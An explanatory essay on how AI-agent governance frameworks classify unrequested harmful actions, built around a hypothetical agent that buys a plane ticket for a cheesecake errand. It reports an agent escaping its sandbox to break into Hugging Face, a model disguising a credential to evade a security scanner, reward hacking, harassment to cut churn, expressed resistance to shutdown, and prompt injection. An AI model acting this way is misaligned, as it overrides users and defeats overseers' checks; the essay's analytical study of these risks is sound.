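# How governance frameworks for AI agents classify harmful actions nobody asked for

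## What counts as a harmful action nobody asked for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with little direct supervision, taking actions such as sending messages, editing files or paying bills. Agents sometimes do damage that the person who set the task did not want and that no attacker caused. Since 2023, AI companies, academic researchers, security bodies and governments have published frameworks that sort the harms of AI agents into categories and recommend precautions, but the frameworks disagree on which category this kind of damage belongs in.

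### How a request becomes an action

People tend to give agents short requests. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) gives the example "help plan my wedding". The agent might research venues and vendors, compare prices and draw up a budget. The request does not specify how much the agent may spend, whom it may contact or whether it may pay a deposit. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this underspecification, which it defines as the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. A user who had to spell out every step would gain little by delegating, so any useful agent involves some underspecification.

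*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with an execution loop and tools. The model only produces text. The surrounding software gives it the goal and the agent's findings so far, and the model writes a next step, such as a search or a purchase. The software carries out that step through a tool (a browser, a mail account, a payment service), feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the loop.

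Permissions determine which of these steps take effect. Without payment details, the software can't act on a model's instruction to "buy the ticket", but with a stored card and no check, it completes the purchase. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may read the files in its directory but must ask a person before it changes code or systems. Users can also grant lasting permission for routine tasks, which reduces interruptions but gives them fewer chances to catch errors.

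OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties behind an AI agent. The model developer trains the model, which broadly sets its capabilities and tendencies. The system deployer builds and runs the agent on top of that model, writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a task. These roles can overlap. In the paper's scheduling assistant example, OpenAI develops the model and shares the deployer's role with the company that builds the app, while the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

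### The cheesecake case

The same white paper includes a story that illustrates most of the difficulties. Its introduction first describes an agent working well. A user asks for help baking a good chocolate cake tonight, and the agent works out the ingredients, finds vendors and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. Later, a user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of buying the supplies locally, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

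The airfare purchase goes far beyond the errand, although the user's permission to spend money evidently covered airfares as well as eggs. It is also irreversible, because nobody checked while the user could still get a refund. Shavit and colleagues list four parties who could have prevented the loss (the developer, the deployer, the user and the airline), so each can blame the others.

The story is hypothetical, and it leaves out one thing that matters a good deal for classification, namely why the agent bought the ticket.

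### The definition and its borders

An unrequested harmful action is a harmful act that an agent takes without its user requesting it or an attacker inducing it. The word "unrequested" would be of little use alone, because users do not explicitly request most of what an agent does. In the cheesecake case, for example, the user did not name a shop or a brand of cream cheese, and would have been glad to let the agent choose both.

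An action can count as harmful when it hurts people other than the user, even if the agent succeeds at its task. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent that a company instructs to reduce customer churn. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages reduce cancellations and escalates until the messages amount to harassment, while still doing well by the measure the company gave it.

The closest published definition comes from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer much as a person would. The paper defines an "unintended behavior" as unsafe behaviour that deviates from the user's intentions and arises from harmless instructions in a harmless environment. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to set up a restricted account by editing the configuration of SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a computer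 remotely. The agent turns on password login for the whole machine, which opens every account to a weaker form of authentication.

Jones and colleagues measure deviation against what the user intended, and treat the request as an imperfect proxy for it. A request that captured the intention fully would have to list every constraint, rule and expectation, which nobody can do and which would defeat the purpose of asking in ordinary language. Someone therefore has to infer what the user wanted from shared assumptions, context and the security norms of the field, as human annotators and automated evaluators did in the experiments. This means that deciding whether a user asked for an action takes judgement, which is easy for the plane ticket and harder for many smaller actions.

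The narrower definition also excludes "general mistakes", which the broader one includes. If an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save, the loss does not count as an unintended behaviour, because the agent must have directed a coordinated effort at the harmful outcome. The rationale is that more capable models will probably make fewer such slips anyway, while misplaced effort points to a lasting safety problem. This is a sensible way to choose research targets, but it is less convenient for governance, since the user loses the file and needs the same backup whether the agent slipped or made a coordinated effort to delete it.

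To find such behaviour, the team built a system called AutoElicit. For an ordinary computer task, a language model proposes a plausible harm and a small rewording of the request that makes the harm more likely. The system then runs the agent and revises the wording based on what the agent did, while keeping the request realistic and harmless. With Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search produced harm from up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that spanned several applications. Because the search was designed to find harm, these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter such an action. They do show that an agent can cause harm without a malicious user or an attacker.

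Small changes to the cheesecake case show what lies outside the definition.

If a user tells the agent to buy a ticket to Japan with a stolen card, and the agent does so, this is misuse, because the user wants the harm. Whether an action counts as unrequested depends on what the user asked for, not on the user's character. If the same thief had asked only for cheesecake supplies and the agent had bought the ticket anyway, the purchase would still be unrequested.

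Now suppose the user is honest, but the agent opens a recipe page where a stranger has planted instructions for any visiting agent to book a flight through a particular seller. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection, and the result is hijacking. The user did not ask for this ticket either, but an outsider caused the purchase. In April 2026 Anthropic likewise separated the risk that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users intend from the risk that attackers trick them into costly actions.

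In a third version, the agent searches for an hour, finds no shop that delivers and reports that it has bought nothing. The user has no cake but is otherwise unharmed. This is non-performance, though OpenAI's term "failure" covers both this and the plane ticket. The line between non-performance and harmful action is a matter of degree, because an agent that buys the wrong flour has also wasted a little of the user's money. The line can also shift with the task. An agent that fails to renew an insurance policy may leave its user exposed to a large loss without having done anything, whereas failing to order a cake only spoils an evening.

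### Four causes of one plane ticket

At least four different things could have gone wrong inside the agent.

The agent may have misread the request, taking "supplies for a Japanese cheesecake" to mean supplies it had to fetch in Japan. The SSH case also belongs here, since Jones and colleagues say the agent took the machine-wide change to be part of the task because the instruction was subtly ambiguous.

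An agent can also understand a request but fill a gap in it badly. If a user asks for a purchase without naming a budget or a place to buy, the agent has to choose both. Anthropic describes an agent that is asked to "organize my files", deletes what it takes for duplicates and moves the rest into a new folder structure. The user wanted the files organized but hadn't said how much the agent could change. Shavit and colleagues propose giving agents default assumptions for such gaps, for instance that users prefer not to spend money, and a general preference for the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal.

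Another agent might use a means that someone had ruled out. Suppose the deployer has blocked travel purchases. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent that is allowed to send email could get around a restriction like this by persuading someone to make the purchase for it. They expect fixed restrictions to become less effective as agents become more capable, especially if the model has not been trained to respect them.

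Last, the agent may have been pursuing some other goal, which training can produce without anyone intending it. Chan and colleagues describe a system that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Its training rewarded only the score, so it left the course and circled indefinitely because circling scored well. An agent trained with rewards for completed purchases might similarly buy whatever it could. Chocron and colleagues give a real and more serious example of diverging objectives. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

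All four agents leave the same line on the card statement, so the charge alone can't distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to read their reasoning, since most current agents write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they act. Jones and colleagues use these traces to tell deliberate effort from slips, but call them an imperfect proxy, because a trace may not reflect the computation that produced the action and a model may conceal what it is doing. Asking the agent afterwards is worse, since according to Shavit and colleagues, an agent that has to justify a past action is likely to make up an explanation. Anthropic also concedes that it is hard to evaluate the malign and benign causes of such behaviour at the same time.

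Repeating the task under changed conditions can help rule out some explanations. If the agent buys locally once the user states a budget of thirty dollars, it becomes more likely that the agent had filled a gap in the request badly. If it still buys the ticket, a simple gap in the request cannot explain the purchase. But a deployer who has only the record of one incident often can't tell which of the four explanations is right.

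### Sorting by cause, by harm or by control

A taxonomy of AI risks can classify an event by its cause, by the damage it did, or by the control that would have stopped it. The plane ticket case falls into a different category under each approach.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies risks by cause and by domain, and its 2026 version applies both schemes to 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it came before or after deployment. The ticket could be classed as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment, but one could equally trace it to the human decision to give the agent a payment card. The category "other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of people and systems, or whose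 source is unclear, and it holds 21% of the coded risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either humans or AI is a simplification.

The choice of cause affects which harms are grouped together. Chocron and colleagues sort by the intent of the operator, their word for whoever builds and deploys the agent, and call harm "unintentional" when the operator did not seek it. The misread request and the poisoned recipe page therefore fall into one category, although the second involves an attacker. This grouping suits their aim of tracing a harmful agent back to the responsible account, because they need to know whether the operator is trying to avoid discovery, and an operator who is the victim of a prompt injection is not. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to improve the model or filter web pages, because it does not separate the model's mistakes from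 attacks.

Sorting actions by harm can avoid questions about cause, since the damage is usually visible. Jones and colleagues sort security harms by whether the agent compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. The SSH change counts as a harm to integrity, whatever led to it. The ticket doesn't fit this scheme well, because nothing is wrong with the user's computer. The second scheme of Slattery and colleagues is much wider, with seven domains and 24 subdomains, but none of these is simply a user's loss of money. The ticket falls in the domain for failures of AI systems, where its subdomain depends on the cause. It belongs under goals that conflict with human ones if the agent was pursuing a goal of its own, and under lack of capability if the agent was merely unreliable.

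*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups risks by which precautions would help. Its four areas, which may overlap, are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many parties and that no change to one person or system would have prevented. The paper deals with harm on the scale of humanity, but its distinction between misalignment and mistakes also applies to harms as small as a wasted airfare. If the AI system knowingly caused harm that its developer did not intend, that is misalignment, and the remedies are better oversight in training, then monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. If the system did not know, that is a mistake, for which Shah and colleagues recommend testing, gradual deployment and automatic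 checks on actions. They use "know" very broadly, so even an instinctive bias the model has learned can count. Someone must still use unreliable traces to judge what the agent knew.

A scheme can also classify an action by the missing control, regardless of what the agent knew. An approval step, which makes the agent wait for a person to authorise an action, would probably have caught the ticket purchase whether the agent had misread the request or filled a gap in it badly. Under this scheme the event is a purchase without approval, and a deployer can classify it on the day it happens. The drawback is that an agent pursuing some other goal falls into the same category, even though it may respond to a new approval step by looking for a person to email.

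## Agency as a source of harm in Chan et al. (2023)

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms, so they started from a property of AI systems, which they call agency, and asked what harm to expect as systems acquire more of it. Taxonomies that sort by cause, harm or control start instead from an event that has already happened. Chan and colleagues had few such events to work with when they presented their paper in June 2023. AutoGPT, a program that chains calls to a language model to carry out a high-level task unattended, was still new.

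### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more it has of four characteristics, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the freedom that a request like "help plan my wedding" leaves the system to choose its method. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make long-range predictions.

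Chan et al. (2023) use a literature review as an example. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching and compiling itself, as OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that browses the web, could already do to some extent. The user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant but, as Chan et al. note, can no longer do so either. Delegating these choices saves the user work, but it also removes the chance to notice a bad one.

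Chan et al. (2023) compare people and AI systems to the principals and agents in principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). The two parties have different incentives and information, and the principal doesn't tell the agent how to do the work.

Agency in this sense is more than autonomy. The paper takes autonomy to mean running for a long time without a human operator, which corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but Chan and colleagues deny that they have agency, because they work strictly within the factory and their actions affect only the intended outcome, such as the product on the line. A robot that welds the same seam all night needs no supervision, but it can't choose its method or affect anything beyond the seam.

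The description is a little idealised, since a robot arm can also hit a worker. In the paper's terms, that injury would be the malfunction of a machine without agency. Chan and colleagues separate agency from malfunction in software too, writing that they "view agency as distinct from mistakes or bugs". They were arguing against the view that designers fully control what they build. Earlier authors had already pointed to bugs, including faulty modelling assumptions and poor performance, as one way designers lose control. Chan and colleagues wanted to draw attention to systems that can produce unforeseen outcomes without any bug, though they insist that people remain responsible for the results.

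### From rising rents to a boat in a lagoon

Chan et al. (2023) group the harms they anticipate into three classes. One class is systemic, delayed harms, which pervade a society and appear some time after their cause. The paper's example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each decision by such a system may look unimportant, but together they can cause damage that is hard to repair. Chan et al. see a similar danger in social media recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the reward is engagement over a long period, the system has an incentive to change what its users like or believe.

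Collective disempowerment means that a community loses the capacity to decide how to govern itself, and the paper describes two forms. In the first, people may lose power to AI systems. A government might hand taxation policy to an AI system outright, or many organisations might each delegate a little more because it benefits them, with none of them finding the overall loss large enough to worry about. People would then struggle to learn the reasons behind policy, since analysing one decision doesn't reveal the plan behind a long series of them. In the second, power may concentrate in what Burrell and Fourcade call the "coding elite", the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms of the digital world. Industry already dominated large-scale machine-learning research, and more agentic systems would let it use software for tasks that software couldn't do before,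 such as running a business.

Chan and colleagues call the remaining class "harms yet to be identified". The name is slightly misleading, because the two behaviours in this class, reward hacking and the pursuit of instrumental goals, were already familiar, though nobody could yet specify the damage they might do.

Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits its reward signal to achieve a goal in an unforeseen and perhaps undesirable way. The paper's example is the *CoastRunners* boat that circled for points, from an experiment described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the route. The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared.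 It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

Chan and colleagues cite evidence that reward hacking can increase abruptly with larger models or longer training, because a more capable model finds more loopholes in its reward. They also doubt that knowing about the problem would be enough to stop deployment, since designers may go ahead if others bear the harm or if it seems unlikely to happen soon.

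An instrumental goal is one that helps a system reach the goal it was given. Some instrumental goals, such as getting money, are called convergent because they help with a wide range of goals. Chan and colleagues worry that a system could seek power over people, for instance by manipulation or threats, without any malicious instruction to do so. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which a language model trained with more reinforcement learning more often expressed goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

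### Where the plane ticket would go

The ticket purchase in the cheesecake case fits at least three of the four characteristics of agency. The user didn't specify where to shop, the agent dealt with the airline without a person in between, and it acted as if pursuing a goal. It may also have planned ahead, if it intended the flight as a step towards shopping in Japan. Yet Chan et al. (2023) has no obvious place for the purchase, even though the paper is about harm from agency.

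A wasted airfare would be a systemic harm only if a great many agents did something similar. It isn't a delayed harm in the paper's sense either, because the money was lost at once, even though the user noticed late. Nor does it disempower a community, but in discussing that harm Chan and colleagues give a warning that fits the agent's conduct well. They write that even a system successfully trained on a correct objective may do "something completely different" in a new environment. However, they are explaining how a group might lose control of a system it had come to depend on, which is a much bigger problem than buying an unwanted ticket.

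The remaining category is "harms yet to be identified." If the agent's training rewarded any purchase, the ticket is reward hacking. If the agent planned to shop in Japan, the flight served an instrumental goal in the broad sense, though not a convergent one, because a flight to Japan helps with very few goals. A plain misreading of "supplies for a Japanese cheesecake" fits neither description, and the separation of agency from mistakes seems to exclude it. Shavit and colleagues avoid this problem because their term "failure" covers the ticket.

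Part of the difficulty is that the paper switches halfway from classifying harms by their effects to classifying them by their causes. Systemic harm and disempowerment are kinds of damage to society, whereas reward hacking and instrumental goals are kinds of behaviour that could cause damage of any size. The scheme can therefore classify the ticket by its cause, if somebody can establish that cause, but it has no category for the user's loss.

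The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, does have a class for the boat case, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". It records the AI system as the cause and the outcome as unintentional. It also gives the timing as post-deployment, which is odd because OpenAI was training the boat for an internal benchmark. With a ready-made class, the person filing a case doesn't have to decide where to put it, but they still have to use judgement to choose the other labels.

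### A gap or a choice

Chan and colleagues could have used an existing category for accidents. In the 2019 GovAI essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe credit earlier analysts with describing harm from intentional misuse and harm from accidental system failures. They argue that these two categories leave out other risks, such as AI's effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence. Chan and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, so they presumably knew of the accident category and chose not to use it.

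A few months before the paper appeared, Krueger, one of its 22 authors, objected to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) He argued that the word absolves people who develop and deploy a technology when they should have known better. In the comments, he added that a known side effect is not an accident, and that the word may lead people to conclude that developers need only be more careful, when incentives are pushing those developers to be less careful. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, and said elsewhere in the discussion that "unintentional" would usually be a better word. He was speaking for himself, and about catastrophes, but the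 same dislike of "accident" would explain the paper's focus on the pressures behind an event rather than on the event alone.

There is also a practical case for the omission. If the purpose is to anticipate harms, it makes sense to focus on those that individual victims are unlikely to detect. A tenant whose rent has gone up because many landlords use the same algorithm may not know there is anything to complain about, whereas a person who finds an unwanted airfare on a card statement will complain without any help from researchers. Other researchers had also published taxonomies of failures in individual products, and Chan and colleagues cite several.

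The paper's own four characteristics give a reason not to omit mistakes. If a search engine makes the same misreading, it returns a page of flights to Tokyo and the user searches again. An agent spends the money, because it acts on the world directly and nobody told it which steps to take. Agency therefore makes the same mistake more expensive. By setting mistakes aside as a separate subject, Chan and colleagues leave out a kind of harm that their account of agency explains rather well.

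I think a paper about what society should watch for can reasonably omit a class for single acts. Its exclusion of mistakes is harder to defend, and it still matters because later work adopted the paper's terms. For example, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic products, uses the four characteristics as its working description of an agentic system.

### The objection that AI often does not work

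A sceptic could call an agent that buys a plane ticket for a cake just a bad product. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued similarly about AI in general in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. From a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology led to the reported harm. In Michigan, for example, the MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. The paper sorts the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures such as a vendor's overstated claims.

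The ticket fits this taxonomy as an engineering failure of one type, a missing safety feature. The taxonomy's example of this type is a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave of the hand. The company found in testing that the sensor could switch off the alarm when nobody intended it, and the product had no failsafe to prevent this. An agent that can spend money without an approval step has much the same defect.

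Raji and colleagues called the fear that people might lose control of a highly intelligent autonomous agent "extremely premature". They argued that this fear assumes the industry can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective and only has to choose the right one. Their cases showed that the industry often could not get its products to work at all.

Chan and colleagues consider an objection to their project that follows from this. If more agentic systems fail as often as existing ones, companies may decline to deploy them, leaving little harm to anticipate. They accept that such failures are a barrier to deployment, and they would welcome restrictions on it because the failures do the most harm to already marginalised groups. But they judge the barrier weak compared with the hype and investment behind AI. A company that deploys agents needs less human labour than its competitors,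 and may get better results because a system that can choose its own method searches a wider range of solutions. Militaries also have their own reasons to fear falling behind.

The evidence in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* supports this reply, because most of its cases involve systems that organisations deployed even though they did not work. For example, New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

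Developments since 2023 support what Chan and colleagues said about deployment. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that developers had released or substantially updated 24 of them in 2024 and 2025. Only four came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, and the team found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. The index omits agents that companies held back, and developers may have tested agents without publishing the results. Still, the figures don't suggest that companies waited to release their agents until they had publicly shown them to be reliable.

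On reliability, the evidence favors Raji and colleagues. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, measuring whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and limits the damage when it does. It found that reliability had improved noticeably less than capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that even leading agents are unreliable enough to pose risks and to hamper deployment in many contexts, so unreliability does limit deployment to some extent, although Chan and colleagues called it a weak barrier.

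The claim that worries about control were premature has held up less well, because the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was a functioning system.

The cheesecake case also shows why the two positions are more compatible than they seem. An agent buys the ticket only if it mistakenly decides that getting a cake requires an international booking and is capable of completing that booking. A weaker agent would get stuck on the payment page and do no harm. If capability keeps improving faster than reliability, more agents may be able to carry out their mistakes.

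### Visibility into AI Agents

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a chapter on "Risks from malfunctions", which includes a taxonomy of ways AI products fail to function. A paper from Chan's circle that appeared in January 2024 has no separate heading for malfunction.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways for deployers, regulators and others to find out where agents are operating and what they are doing. Alan Chan, David Krueger and Nitarshan Rajkumar worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. The 2024 paper combines the four characteristics into one definition: a system has more agency the more it pursues long-term goals by acting directly on the world, without people stepping in or telling it how to reach them.

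It lists five risks, and says that it does not intend the list as an exhaustive taxonomy:

- malicious use, in which agents let people cause harm that used to require expertise
- overreliance and disempowerment, as people and institutions come to depend on agents for high-stakes tasks
- delayed and diffuse impacts, such as bias in an agent that hires staff over many years
- multi-agent risks, which arise when many agents interact or share the same weakness
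- sub-agents, which an agent creates to do part of its work and which add further points of failure

The list now includes misuse, which was absent in 2023, and no longer includes reward hacking or instrumental goals. Accidents have no entry of their own but appear under two others. Under overreliance, the paper notes that an agent may malfunction because of a design flaw or an attack, and that a user without the relevant expertise may not notice. This groups the misread request with the poisoned recipe page, as Chocron and colleagues later did. Under sub-agents, the paper says that each one may malfunction, be vulnerable to attack or otherwise act contrary to the user's intentions. That last phrase comes close to describing an unrequested harmful action, but the paper applies it only to sub-agents. The closest match to the cheesecake case is in the introduction to the list, where the paper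 warns that without a human in the loop an agent may take several consequential actions in rapid succession before anyone notices.

The remedies fit the unwanted plane ticket better than the list of risks does. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes identifiers that show when an agent is making a request, real-time monitoring of its activity, and logs for investigating incidents. It mentions a flight booking website as a typical service for an agent to use. If an airline could see that an agent was buying a ticket, it could ask for further assurance before taking payment. A deployer could flag any transaction above a certain amount and pause it until the user explicitly approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. This kind of monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, so it would probably stop an expensive flight purchase but allow a cheap purchase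 that was equally unwanted.

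## Failure, vulnerability and abuse in OpenAI's 2023 paper

Chan and colleagues set mistakes aside. Later in 2023, Shavit and colleagues put them in a broad category called failure, which also includes tasks that an agent doesn't complete.

### Agenticness

Shavit and colleagues use "agenticness" for how well a system can reach complicated goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and with little supervision. They divide it into four components:

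- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person to achieve, and how wide a range of goals the system can manage. A system that correctly answers questions about both law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed. They may span several fields, involve many parties, require outside tools or last a long time. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
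- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based automated service.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human help. A car that can drive itself in certain conditions has more of it than a car that always needs a driver.

The four characteristics in Chan et al. (2023) mostly describe how much people leave to a system, such as the choice of method, while OpenAI's components of agenticness describe how much the system can accomplish. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance on any given task, but their definitions make the two hard to separate because independent execution depends on reliability. An agent that keeps buying the wrong things therefore scores lower on agenticness, even though it may be doing more damage. The score also doesn't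 reflect whether the agent has a payment card, which affects how much of the user's money it can lose.

This fits the paper's generally favourable view of agents. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness a "helpful property" and an "impact multiplier", meaning that it makes the effects of AI in general larger, more frequent and come sooner. They don't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### One class for useless and damaging results

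In the introduction, Shavit and colleagues write that society will get the full benefit of agents only if it mitigates their "failures, vulnerabilities, and abuses". They cite Chan and colleagues here, although that paper sorts harms quite differently. A footnote defines the three terms. An agent fails if it misses an objective or meets it in an "unsatisfactory or harmful manner". It is vulnerable if an attacker can co-opt or undermine it, and it is abused if someone uses it for harmful purposes.

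Buying the plane ticket is a failure, because no attacker was involved and the user meant no harm. Not getting the cheesecake supplies is enough to meet the definition, so an agent that searched for an hour and gave up would also meet it. Read literally, the definition mentions harm only when the agent achieves its objective, as with the agent that cut customer churn by harassing people. If an agent misses its objective and also does damage, the damage doesn't affect its classification.

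This means that counting failures can hide differences in harm. Suppose two shopping agents each fail on ten errands out of a hundred. The first buys nothing on those ten errands, while the second buys ten unwanted, nonrefundable tickets. Both have a 10% failure rate, but users would prefer the first agent.

The remedies can also conflict. Training an agent to keep trying makes it more useful if it gives up too easily, but an agent that would book a flight to Japan instead of reporting a problem needs to give up sooner. A developer who simply tries to reduce failures may improve the first agent but make the second worse, because stopping to report a difficulty also counts as a failure, even though it is often the best thing an agent can do.

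One defence of the broad class is that its three terms separate harm that involves an attacker or an ill-meaning user from harm that involves neither. Another is that whether a failure is useless or damaging depends on circumstances. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the risks of a web-browsing agent, gives an example. In tests, the agent tended to read complicated strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it got characters wrong. This only spoils the result of a test, but the same mistake with an account number in a real payment could send money to a stranger. A developer who wants to know whether the error is dangerous therefore has to look at what the agent can do with the misread text.

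Shavit and colleagues were aware of the difference, though they didn't build it into their definition. When they discuss testing, they ask how much harm an agent could cause by accident, through "failures of user-alignment". User-alignment is their term for a system's propensity to follow the goals its user specifies.

### The seven practices as a second taxonomy

Most of the paper describes seven practices that could become a shared standard for developers, deployers and users. Each practice implies a point at which somebody could have intervened, though Shavit and colleagues don't present the seven as a classification of harm. The table applies them to the cheesecake case.

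| Practice | Point at which it could stop harm | Effect on the plane ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability for the task | Before anyone delegates the task | Tests show that the agent is unreliable with purchases, so the user keeps the card |
| Constraining the action-space and requiring approval | Before an action takes effect | The software blocks airfares or asks the user first |
| Setting agents' default behaviours | While the model is choosing an action | The agent assumes that the user would rather not spend much, or asks |
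| Legibility of agent activity | During the task or soon after | The user reads the agent's reasoning or log in time to cancel |
| Automatic monitoring | During the task | A second AI system notices that a flight doesn't fit the request |
| Attributability | Before a transaction or after the harm | The airline can find out whose agent is buying |
| Interruptibility and maintaining control | Once harm is under way | The user shuts the agent down before it books a hotel as well |

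This grouping doesn't separate failure, vulnerability and abuse. An approval step could stop the ticket purchase whether the agent misread the request or a malicious web page hijacked the agent. Attributability is aimed largely at people who misuse agents, but it would also help an airline that receives a mistaken booking.

The grouping also partly restores a distinction missing from the definition of failure, between an agent that does nothing useful and one that does damage. If an agent buys nothing, the user has no purchase to approve or reverse, and the airline has nobody to trace. Better testing might have revealed that the agent was useless, but most of the other practices would have helped little. If several of them could have helped, the agent has probably done something damaging. Real incidents would still be awkward to sort this way, because many would fit several rows, as the ticket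 does.

Shavit and colleagues say developers could prevent the ticket purchase by improving reliability and user-alignment, but their seven practices leave out the technical methods for doing so. They explain that these methods were changing too fast for the field to settle on best practices, and that developers could not yet guarantee how a model would behave. Default behaviours are a partial exception, since a developer can train them into the model. Most of the practices are steps people can take outside the model, which may still make the mistake.

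The paper also leaves out security measures to keep attackers from hijacking an agent, so vulnerability, one of the three named problems, has no practice of its own. Shavit and colleagues expect hijacking to be a significant challenge that requires new practices. They also warn that a malicious instruction that takes over an agent could take over the system monitoring it too, and the harm might then go undetected.

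### How small error rates add up

Shavit and colleagues base the practice of evaluating suitability on the point that an agent may need to take many correct actions in a row to complete a long task, so even rare errors can make failure likely. They give no figures for this.

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a task right, independently of the other steps. Its chance of getting all 100 steps of a 100-step task right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the task succeeds only when every step does, the agent fails about 63% of the time.

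Most errors do no damage, however. Suppose 2% of faulty steps do damage. The chance of damage at any one step is then 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, and the chance of at least one damaging step in 100 is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. In a thousand such tasks, roughly 630 would contain an error and 20 would contain a damaging one. If the agent stopped at its first error, the number of tasks with a damaging error would fall to about 13, because the agent couldn't make any further errors.

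The error rate can fall while the rate of damage stays the same. If the developer raises reliability to 99.9% per step, the share of tasks with an error falls from 63% to about 10%. But if 20% of the remaining errors do damage, instead of 2%, the chance of a damaging step is still about 2% per task. A company that reported only its agent's success rate would show a large improvement, even though its users lost files as often as before.

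There are good reasons to doubt the convenient assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. One error can lead to others. When OpenAI tested Operator on code editing, the agent's mistakes in text editors often ruined the task outright or compounded, and the agent kept attempting repairs until its time ran out. Agents can also recover from errors, and OpenAI trained Operator partly to do so. A wrong click that the agent notices and reverses need not spoil the task, so requiring every step to succeed is often too strict.

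Errors may also share a cause. An agent might misread the request in one task out of a hundred, get all hundred steps of that task wrong, and make no errors in the other 99 tasks. Its average reliability would still be 99% per step, but it would complete 99% of its tasks, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. However, the failed task would contain a hundred errors, each of which could do damage. The per-step average is the same for this agent as for one whose errors are scattered across tasks.

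Reliability can also decline during a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which suggests that later steps may be riskier than earlier ones. Extrapolating from an agent's performance on short tasks could therefore overstate its reliability on long ones.

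In the same account, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner that had blocked an attempt to use it. OpenAI concluded that each step in a series can look acceptable while the series leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. A reviewer who counts damaging steps by checking them one at a time might therefore find none, even if the run as a whole caused damage.

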